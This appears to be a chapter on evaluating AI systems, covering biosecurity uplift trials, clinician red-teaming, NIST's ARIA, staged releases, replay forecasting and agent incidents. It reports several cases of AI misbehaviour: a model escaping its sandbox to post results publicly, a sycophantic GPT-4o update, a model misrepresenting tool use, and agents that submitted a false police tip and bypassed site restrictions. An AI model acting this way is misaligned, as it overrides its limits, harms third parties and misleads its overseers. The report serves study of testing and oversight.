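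The participants' behaviour helps explain why strong benchmark scores did not lead to more success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image to one. In the hardest planning task, the models often gave wrong answers. Participants who used them requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. People who used the models most did no better at cell culture, though they may have asked for more help because they were struggling.

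### Larger gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found a much larger effect. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice problems, using language models on some tasks and only the internet on others. Another 47, who had science or technical backgrounds and could program, each worked under just one of these two conditions, usually on a single coding task.

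The paper reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so correct answers became roughly three and a half times as common.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts without models scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than novices using them did, for example 49.2% against 25.3% on a molecular biology test. As in the experiment on medical advice, users' final answers left out much of the correct information the models could produce.

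Almost 90% of participants with access to models gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them. Zhang and colleagues overstate this result when they take it as evidence that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse, because exam-style questions may look too innocent to warrant blocking.

### Why the two studies differ

The type of task is the most likely reason. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both studies, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A person with the right instructions can still contaminate a sample in the laboratory, whereas a correct answer is enough to complete a task at a computer.

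Another possible reason is that models add most when the comparison group cannot easily find the key information. In one of the computer study's eight sets of problems, a long virology task, the researchers gave everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. Novices scored 58.2% with the internet alone and 53.4% with models. The test was flawed, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

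The participants also differed. The ten people who did the written problems had no science background, while half of those in the laboratory came from biological fields. Some of the ten also had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts. Knowing less biology and being better at prompting would both tend to increase the measured uplift. With only ten people, a few unusually good or bad users could have changed the result.

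The age of the models explains little of the contrast, because both studies used models of the same generation, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The laboratory group also had GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Age matters more when applying either result to the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

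The results are also closer than they appear in the headlines. If accuracy without models is 5%, the computer study's interval means models made correct answers about 2.4 to 5.3 times as common. The laboratory study's interval for a typical task reaches 2.6 times, so the two intervals overlap slightly.

### Choosing the comparison group

Both studies compared models with the internet. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may also want to know how much it adds to the models people can already use. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either an early version of Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Assessors checked the plans for 14 things a workable protocol would need.

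The trial was small, covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work. Reflection says its results were not statistically significant and that laboratory trials for more capable models are under way.

Comparing each model with its predecessor helps decide whether to release it, but can miss a large cumulative effect. If each of five successive models raises the odds of success by 30%, the odds will almost quadruple (1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7), but a small trial of each model would probably find no significant change. Including an internet-only group in every trial would reveal the cumulative effect.

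Trials that involve only planning can recruit far more people than laboratory trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of an unreleased model's usefulness for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers invited over 7,000 people, more than 2,000 registered, and 527 usable teams remained after checks on their backgrounds. But the study had four domains and three groups, so each combination had an average of only 44 teams.

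### Clinicians as red-teamers

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Specialist red-teamers know many ways to attack a model, but they may not know that a tidy summary of a patient's notes is dangerous if it omits a drug allergy. In autumn 2024, the Pentagon's AI office and the non-profit Humane Intelligence therefore asked military medical staff to do the testing.

More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three popular language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). The participants were volunteers who made up realistic requests about fictional patients, and the organisers hid the models' names to prevent bias, according to a Pentagon spokesperson in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot,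 CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025).

The exercise produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, some of them related to patients' demographics. The Pentagon disclosed little else. Without the number of conversations, outsiders can't calculate a failure rate, and 800 findings in 1,000 conversations would be much more alarming than 800 in 50,000. The total also doesn't show how many findings were duplicates, how many could have hurt a patient, or whether one model was worse than the others.

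Counts from different exercises are not comparable either. About 40 AI researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems at a two-day event in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. That is about 3.5 per person, compared with about four in the medical exercise. The similarity is meaningless because the two groups had different aims and probably counted different things.

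A better design would also estimate how many faults remain. Suppose two teams of clinicians work separately. The first finds 60 distinct faults, and the second finds 50, including 30 that the first also found. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 50 are probably about half of all the faults, which implies a total of about 100. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 remain. The true number remaining is usually higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones.

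The Pentagon planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future products. This is a sensible way to connect the two kinds of testing, since a developer can rerun a clinician's fictional case after every update. New users will still find faults that the first 200 missed.

### Three kinds of test in one programme

Intended users behave differently when told to break a system than they do in ordinary work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to cover both situations in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. ARIA combines scripted tests of a model, red-teaming and "field testing", in which ordinary people use an application for its normal purpose. NIST's Mark Przybocki argued in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects that nobody knew about in advance.

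Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Each application had to do at least one of three harmless tasks, which NIST (2025) chose to represent more serious risks. Discussing a television series without spoilers stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. Planning a meal around someone's dietary needs stood in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. Planning a trip stood in for the risk that a model confidently states something false.

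*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall et al., 2025) reports results for three of the applications, based on 51 red-teamers, 19 field testers and 196 conversations that trained annotators assessed. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher ones mean more risk that the application is unreliable or unfit for its purpose.

| Application | Scripted test | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
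| Television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

For two of the applications, the scripted test gave the most favourable score. For example, it found no out-of-date information in the travel planner's answers, while annotators found some in the field testers' conversations. NIST's travel script had only five prompts, so it could easily miss problems.

The meal planner did worst in the scripted test. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that field testers may have missed problems that annotators saw, that the model may have handled scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. The first explanation cannot account for the whole difference, because annotators gave the scripted conversations 5.33 and the field testers' conversations 2.50 for broken rules about what the application should reveal or withhold. The script may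 partly explain the gap, since it included a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

These results are useful for generating explanations like these but too uncertain for ranking products. NIST had not yet calculated margins of error, and the meal planner's high score came from a small sample. Some measures also seem doubtful. In field testing, all three applications scored between 7.41 and 7.42 for unnecessary information, which suggests that this measure barely distinguished between them.

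The field testers also had assigned tasks and were not planning real trips, so this was only partly an operational test. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says ARIA is not designed for operational testing or certification. In September 2026 NIST published a manual to help others plan similar evaluations.

### The FRAME proposal

ARIA's scripts contained different questions from the ones its field testers asked, so it is hard to tell why their results differed. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026), who both worked on ARIA's design, propose a programme that would use the same scenarios for scripts and people. The programme, called the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), is based at Virginia State University.

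FRAME would recruit thousands of people to work through realistic tasks online. They would report what they did with the system's output, including whether they corrected it, ignored it or gave up. FRAME would measure the variety in people's behaviour, which Waters calls "user entropy" and which most evaluations try to remove. Scripted chatbots would attempt the same tasks, and people and an AI judge would assess both sets of conversations.

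Having people assess both sets is a good idea because an AI judge may overrate real sessions more than scripted ones, as in the earlier benefits example. The judge's scores alone would then understate the gap between them.

FRAME is still a plan without results. Its participants would do set tasks instead of their own work, and they could report only the problems they noticed. Someone who believes a false answer about their benefits may describe the session as a success. Checking a sample of the answers against the facts would reduce this problem.

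### Stand-ins for attackers and for harm

These methods are most limited in testing for deliberate misuse. The most dangerous users will never volunteer, and no responsible organisation would let participants cause the harm in question, so testers depend on substitutes for both the user and the task. These problems hardly apply to a medical chatbot, whose real users can test it on fictional patients.

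Paid novices are imperfect substitutes for attackers, so a trial may underestimate or overestimate the risk. An attacker might be more determined, have more time and get expert help, which the laboratory trial did not allow. But the trial supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and its participants did not have to hide their work from the police. Nobody knows how far these differences cancel out.

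A large effect in such a trial is therefore more informative than a small one. If students working for hourly pay did far better with a model, a determined group with the same equipment probably would too. But a small effect among students may not hold for people with more skill or patience. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by running separate trials with novices and trained biologists.

A harmless task is a good substitute for a dangerous one if people would fail at both for the same reasons. The laboratory trial's tasks were fairly good substitutes, because growing cells takes much the same skill whatever the virus. ARIA's television task is a much weaker substitute, because developers train models to refuse requests about weapons but seldom to withhold spoilers. How well an application withholds spoilers may therefore not indicate how well it protects dangerous information.

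Harmless tasks also rarely trigger safeguards, so testers can't use them to measure how well the safeguards work. They need a second test in which skilled red-teamers try to get past the safeguards with harmful requests. Combining the two results is difficult, because the people best able to evade a safeguard may be those who need the model's help least. Models may also recognise an artificial task as a test and behave differently, and agents may take unintended actions outside the task.

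Neither kind of test covers practical obstacles outside the laboratory, so evaluators rely on experts to assess them. In her talk *Sandpaper Socks*, Shoemaker (2025), of the evaluation company Frontier Design, argues that scientific performance is "necessary but insufficient" for measuring real risks. For example, a group might choose a less effective weapon because it is easier to hide from the authorities. Her company teams scientists with counterterrorism specialists, and sometimes adds novelists and people from the film industry to suggest less familiar threats. Confidentiality limited her to hypothetical examples, so outsiders can't judge how much this method improves results.

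Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records overestimated how many participants would complete the core tasks in the laboratory trial. They predicted 12% without models and 27% with them, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The researchers also underestimated the difficulty of the full workflow and overestimated that of cell culture, despite having consulted experts and run pilot tests. Experts are still needed to suggest which threats and obstacles to test, but their probabilities should carry little weight until someone has compared their recorded forecasts for several trials with the results.

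## Testing on live use: staged release, monitoring and withdrawal

Testers need people to stand in for bioweapon makers, but a popular chatbot already has millions of real users, so AI developers do much of their operational testing on products already in service. After offline tests, which involve no live users, a new version usually goes through some or all of these steps.

| Step | What it can detect | Whom a fault can hurt |
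|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Faults in long or unusual work that no test writer thought of | Employees, and outsiders if the model can reach the internet |
| Selected outside users | Problems with customers' own data, software and habits | The chosen organisations and the people they serve |
| Live comparison of versions | Differences in what users prefer and do | A random share of users, who often do not know |
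| Staged release | Faults too rare to appear in a small group, and failures under heavy load | A growing share of users |
| Monitoring | New uses, misuse and gradual changes | Everyone who uses the system |
| Withdrawal | Whether the problem disappears with the old version | People who have come to rely on the new version |

### Internal use

Employees make convenient test users because they can describe faults precisely, and the company can inspect their sessions and quickly cut off access. But they are unusually skilled, so they may rarely encounter a fault that is common among customers, as with Transluce's coding agents.

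Internal use is most informative when a new model can do something its predecessors could not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one task, OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal messaging channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had stopped trying at that point, so tests designed around them had not revealed the problem.

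OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session rather than each action separately. It then replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

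One of those misses was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop. It did no damage only because it timed out. The replay also covered only known failures, so it is weak evidence about new ones. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

Pausing access did not undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries to the benchmark cited it.

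### Comparing versions on live traffic

In a live comparison, or A/B test, chance decides which users get the new version and which keep the old one, so a difference between the groups probably comes from the model. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in a rate from *p₁* to *p₂* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many independent observations:

7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

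A small A/B test can measure popularity precisely while revealing almost nothing about rare harms. If users approve of 80% of the old version's answers and 81% of the new one's, about 25,000 ratings in each group are enough to detect the difference. A large chatbot could collect these quickly. If a harm doubles from one conversation in 10,000 to two, detecting the increase takes about 235,000 conversations in each group, and somebody or something has to recognise the harm when it occurs.

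A system's popularity with users is an unreliable guide to whether it helps them. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and they would presumably have rated it well. A test lasting a few days would also miss harms that take months to develop, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

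| Evidence before release | What it showed | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good results, including on behaviour | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test | The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it | Its measures could not separate useful answers from flattering ones |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | Nobody named sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style |

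The OpenAI safety tests that could block a release mostly covered misuse by malicious users. OpenAI also measured problems such as deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact), but mainly to track progress.

OpenAI released the update despite a vague worry about it, because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B result was given too much weight. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for the update, and it used the same kind of ratings as one measure in its A/B tests. Users were therefore likely to approve of the new version whether or not it served them better. This is similar to a defence contractor training its model on the shared test set and then reporting a high score on that set.

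The experts' worry was also easy to investigate. Before the release, a tester could have asked the model the same question many times, changing only the opinion that the user expressed, and counted how often the answer changed to match.

OpenAI thinks that the update's changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The changes involved user ratings, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, so testing the components separately was not enough here either.

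The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI detected the problem and withdrew the update fairly quickly, but only after it had reached every user.

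ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of them over the weekend, at most about 5 million people would have used it. But a smaller first stage helps only if the developer checks for the right problems. The A/B test was already a small first stage, and its favourable results led OpenAI to continue.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before release.

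The first promise matters most because, under it, the experts' doubts could have stopped the update. It is also the hardest to apply, since experienced testers will often dislike something about a new model. The alpha phase would bring earlier and more detailed criticism, but volunteers tend to be enthusiasts and may not resemble someone who turns to ChatGPT for comfort after a divorce. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on such personal uses, which had become much more common within a year.

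### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer can learn something about how a new model might behave in real use without exposing any user to it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers took real ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a random user message. They left the old model's earlier replies in place and had the new model write the next one. An AI grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

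After release, the researchers ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations to check the forecast. In total, they used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. For the latest, GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

A forecast needs conversations chosen at random. OpenAI also has a set of "Production Benchmarks", built from cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Such hard cases are good for finding faults but less reliable for forecasting. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, tests built from hard cases correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 comparisons, while replay did so in 12.

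Replay compared less well with a simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. It did better mainly where the rate had changed substantially, giving the better forecast in 8 of those 11 cases. Developers probably care most about these cases, but they cannot know in advance which ones they are.

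The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The researchers traced such errors by running a third test after release, in which they replayed the new model on its own users' conversations. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

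real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations ÷ forecast)

The first ratio, the real rate divided by the replay rate, measures how far the replay software differs from the live product. The second, the replay rate divided by the forecast, measures how far users' conversations have changed. For example, a forecast might be 10 cases per 100,000, while the replay rate on the new conversations is 12 and the real rate is 30. The real rate is three times the forecast, and the ratios are 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5 and 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2, so most of the error comes from the difference in software.

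For GPT-5.4, too, the largest errors came mainly from the replay software. If the software had matched the live product perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve software more easily than predict what people will ask.

The forecast and the rate observed in live use can agree and both be wrong, because both come from the same AI grader. If the grader misses half of the bad answers, both figures will be half the true rate. The developer still needs people to check a sample and correct the automatic scores.

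Replayed conversations look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

Outsiders can also use the method, though less accurately. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. An outside auditor could use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common, but not to check a developer's claim that a failure rate has fallen by a third.

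### New uses and tool-using agents

Replaying old conversations through a new model tests it only on what people asked of the old one. If a benefits office lets its chatbot start submitting claims, no past conversation will show a claimant missing a wrong date on a form the chatbot filled in. Replaying more conversations won't reveal the resulting harm.

Replay also stops after one answer, so it does not show how the user would have reacted. In early experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. That may not hold for harms that build up slowly, such as a chatbot encouraging a false belief.

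Replaying conversations can also miss very rare failures. If a disaster occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it.

Agents that use tools are even harder to test, because what they see depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original session. Running the unreleased model on the live systems would solve this, but could cause the damage the developer wants to predict.

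The researchers instead had another AI model invent the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the responses realistic, they gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services.

A judge model then compared each simulated session with a real one and tried to identify the real one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

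This is a strong result for coding work where the company has kept the files. But the judge and the simulator used the same underlying model, so the judge may have shared the simulator's blind spots. The original session is also less useful when the new model takes a different route, which is when a developer most needs the test.

### When realistic tests reach real people

Live websites are the most realistic place to test a web agent, but the people who run them have not agreed to take part. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a case.

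The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. For 81 days, nobody who could have corrected the record knew that the tip was false. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (date from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*).

Two days after notifying the police, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour:

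- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal, and said that in most cases Claude had worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore cannot check its judgement about the effects.

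Tests of hacking skills had already caused more serious incidents. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents during tests built by an outside partner. The partner's software told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. Anthropic found the fourth, from January, only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

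In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These were hacking tasks with the safeguards switched off, so the figure is not an estimate of how often customers' agents misbehave. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

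Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October. The access will stay off until the company is confident that it can monitor and control its agents, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. The decision was sensible, though "confident" is a vague condition for restoring access.

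The suspension makes some tests less realistic. A copy of the police form on Anthropic's own server would have revealed the same fault without involving the police. But a few hundred copied pages lack the variety of the web, and a model may recognise them as fake. If a test needs the live site, the tester can ask the site's owner for permission.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes its rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. It asks them to keep hacking tests off the internet by default and to check this before every test. They must also confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it. A monitor should end any run that goes outside the test's limits.

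The rules also require testers to state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". This makes the test safer, but it means the test can show only whether a model obeys a clear limit, not what the model does when a hurried customer forgets to state one. Testers can study that case safely in a closed copy of the customer's systems.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

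Developers can also limit harm by choosing who gets a model. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, from general release (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, 2026). The company gave the model to selected organisations through the Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

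Anthropic started with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it announced an expansion to around 200 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. 9to5Mac (2026) also reported that Anthropic thought models this capable needed stronger safeguards before general release.

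The partners used the model on their own software, so they could find out whether it detected real flaws and whether their engineers could handle the number of reports. They could not show how criminals would use the model, and Anthropic had chosen them partly because they were unlikely to misuse it.

In the next stage, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available with safeguards against cyberattacks, while a small group of vetted partners used Mythos 5 without them. Anthropic could not learn from the partners' experience how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work or how easily an attacker could get past them, so it needed to test both separately before the general release.

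Vetting users does not limit what the model does. The UK AI Security Institute is about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find, but Mythos 5 still affected outsiders during the institute's tests.

Access can also end for reasons unrelated to test results. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a period when Mythos 5 was unavailable, after which it returned for a set of US organisations once the government lifted export controls. An organisation that relies on a model at an early stage needs another way to do the work if the model becomes unavailable.

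### Consent and privacy

Many people object that developers use the public as test subjects. Patients in a drug trial normally agree to take part, learn the risks and can leave. ChatGPT users had no such informed choice about the GPT-4o update in April 2025, because OpenAI had expected it to be subtle and did not actively announce it. Users who received bad advice after the update had no particular reason to suspect the new version.

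Developers can reply that some faults appear only in real use, and that a company that ran no live tests would still release updates, but to everybody at once. An A/B test exposes fewer people to an unproven version and makes its effects easier to measure. This is a good reason to test an update on 1% of users before releasing it to the rest. It doesn't justify skipping an offline test that could have found the fault, or continuing a live test after experts have raised a concern that nobody has investigated.

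Tests that could do more harm should require more consent. Few people would want a consent form for a change in how a chatbot formats lists. But if a change affects how the chatbot responds to people in distress, the developer could reasonably limit it to informed volunteers at first and let them switch back. Volunteers are less representative, so the developer would learn less about other users, but that loss is acceptable when the alternative is to experiment on vulnerable people without telling them.

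Employees have agreed to work for the company, but they may find it hard to refuse an experimental tool that their manager wants them to use. Third parties haven't consented at all. The Philadelphia police, for example, were not Anthropic's customers, so its terms of service could not have given consent on their behalf. The only real way to protect third parties is to run tests that can't reach them.

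Replaying old conversations avoids exposing users to a new model but uses their private messages. OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying information, used only conversations from people who had allowed it to use their data to improve its models, and published only totals. These protections are substantial, but a detailed story about a rare illness and a family dispute may identify someone even without a name, and may concern relatives who never used ChatGPT.

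Privacy protections also make the forecasts less complete. The replay study left out business customers and temporary chats, and people with sensitive problems may be more likely than others to use temporary chats or refuse permission. Even if harmful answers are rare in the remaining conversations, they may not be rare in the conversations of these people. The developer should say which users its forecast leaves out, and could recruit some of them for a separate study with explicit consent.

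### When a release counts as an operational test

Every release produces data, but a release is a planned operational test only if someone has decided beforehand what to learn from it and how to respond to the result. The following example shows how a planned test of the benefits chatbot might differ from an ordinary release.

| | Mere deployment | Planned operational test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "How is it going?" | Do claimants who use the chatbot submit more correct claims than those who use the website? |
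| Measures | Number of users and their ratings | Correct claims, serious errors, time taken and the number of people who give up |
| Stopping rule | Managers react if complaints become loud | The office pauses the chatbot after a second serious error in the first 500 sessions |
| Accountable owner | Nobody in particular | A named official who can pause the chatbot and must explain any decision to continue |

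The office can calculate in advance how likely its stopping rule is to end the test. If serious errors occur in one session in 1,000, which the office considers acceptable, the rule has a 9% chance of stopping the test unnecessarily. If they occur in one in 100, it has a 96% chance of stopping the test within 500 sessions, but that chance falls to 71% if clerks notice only half of the errors. Because the rule depends on clerks noticing errors, the office should pay for them to check sessions before it opens the chatbot to more people.

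By this standard, the trials at Penda Health's clinics were operational tests, and the GPT-4o release was mostly deployment. OpenAI ran an A/B test, but none of its measures assessed whether the new version was good for the people who liked it. OpenAI also decided how much weight to give the experts' doubts after it had seen the favourable numbers, when stopping meant giving up an update that was ready to release.

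The owner needs both the authority to stop the release and an incentive to use it. An engineer who can see the harm but cannot pause the system lacks that authority. If an executive can pause the system but earns a bonus for releasing on time, the bonus is an incentive not to pause it.

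## Who runs the tests and who controls the evidence

A manager who would lose a bonus by delaying a release may also decide which tests to run and who sees the results. An outside tester can correct for this, but needs to know the system well without depending on the people who built it, which is hard. A tester who works with the developer from early on can find faults while they are still easy to fix, but after months of shared meetings may start to defend the product or accidentally reveal what the next test contains.

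Suppose a benefits office hires a tester to work beside its chatbot's developer. The tester notices that the chatbot cannot read photographed letters, and the developer fixes it. The tester also mentions that the final test will include many disputed tenancies, and the developer adds 200 tenancy cases to the training data. Both conversations improved the chatbot, but the second also spoiled part of the test. The office can no longer use a good score on tenancies to judge how the chatbot handles a subject that nobody warned the developer about.

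### Five kinds of independence

A tester may be free to plan a test but not to publish the result, or the other way round, so it helps to consider each kind of independence separately.

| Independence in | What it requires | What the two sides can safely share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The tester can add a question and refuse to drop one | The questions and measures, but not the withheld test cases |
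| Execution | The developer's staff do not help the system or its users during the test | Equipment, and any support that real users will also have |
| Data access | The tester chooses which records to examine | Nearly all the developer's records |
| Judgement | Nobody's pay or promotion depends on the tester's conclusion | Corrections of factual errors |
| Publication | The tester can publish an unwelcome finding | A short review to remove secrets, if the tester can say what is missing |

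Sharing plans and data does little harm and brings most of the benefit of working together. The main risk in sharing data is that the developer chooses which records the tester sees. If 100 of the chatbot's 1,000 sessions failed and the developer leaves out half of the failures as "not representative", the tester will measure a failure rate of 5.3% instead of 10%.

Developers also worry that outside testers will leak confidential information. To reduce this risk, METR tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

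Judgement is the hardest to share. The first Penda study was not fully independent because OpenAI had a role in it, but the doctors who rated the notes did not know which officers had AI Consult. Such blinding is a good partial substitute for independence, because raters can't favour a product if they don't know where it was used.

A veto over publication can make even an honest report misleading. Suppose a reader thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and reviewers approve 90% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones. If the review will be published whatever it finds, a favourable report raises the reader's probability that the system is safe from 50% to 69%. But suppose the developer commissions three separate reviews and can suppress the bad ones. At least one will be favourable for 99.9% of safe systems and 78% of unsafe ones, so a favourable report raises the probability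 only to 56%. Announcing every review before it starts would largely solve this problem, since readers would notice a missing report.

### The legal limit on contractors

For the largest US weapons programmes, Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars the contractor's employees from being involved in conducting the required operational test. The rule's heading refers to the "impartiality" of contractor personnel. A contractor's employee has an interest in the weapon passing and might repair a fault before anyone records it. The contractor's technicians are also not representative of real users, as the earlier example of the turret suggests.

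The rule has an exception for contractor employees who will operate, maintain or support the system in combat. Excluding them would make the test less realistic, because the troops would lack help they will have in the field. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that buys an AI tool. The vendor's engineer belongs in the trial if the engineer will always be on call, but an engineer who comes only for the six weeks of the trial will probably make the results better than they would be in normal use.

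The law also restricts the director's use of outside advisers who may not be impartial. The U.S. Code (2011) allowed the director to waive this restriction by stating in writing that there were enough safeguards, and required the Pentagon's inspector general to review each waiver. A similar exception would be useful in AI, where many people who understand the newest models have worked for or with the companies that make them.

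Testers may still use the contractor's data and ask its engineers how the system works. The ban on contractor employees covers only major programmes, so a small AI tool could fall outside it.

### Separate organisations or one

Separate test organisations make it more likely that somebody records bad news. The Navy overruled its own test force on the F/A-18 in 1982, but Congress could learn that the aircraft lacked range because the force had reported it. Developer testing and operational testing also require different work, and a team that wrote the requirements is badly placed to notice that they were wrong.

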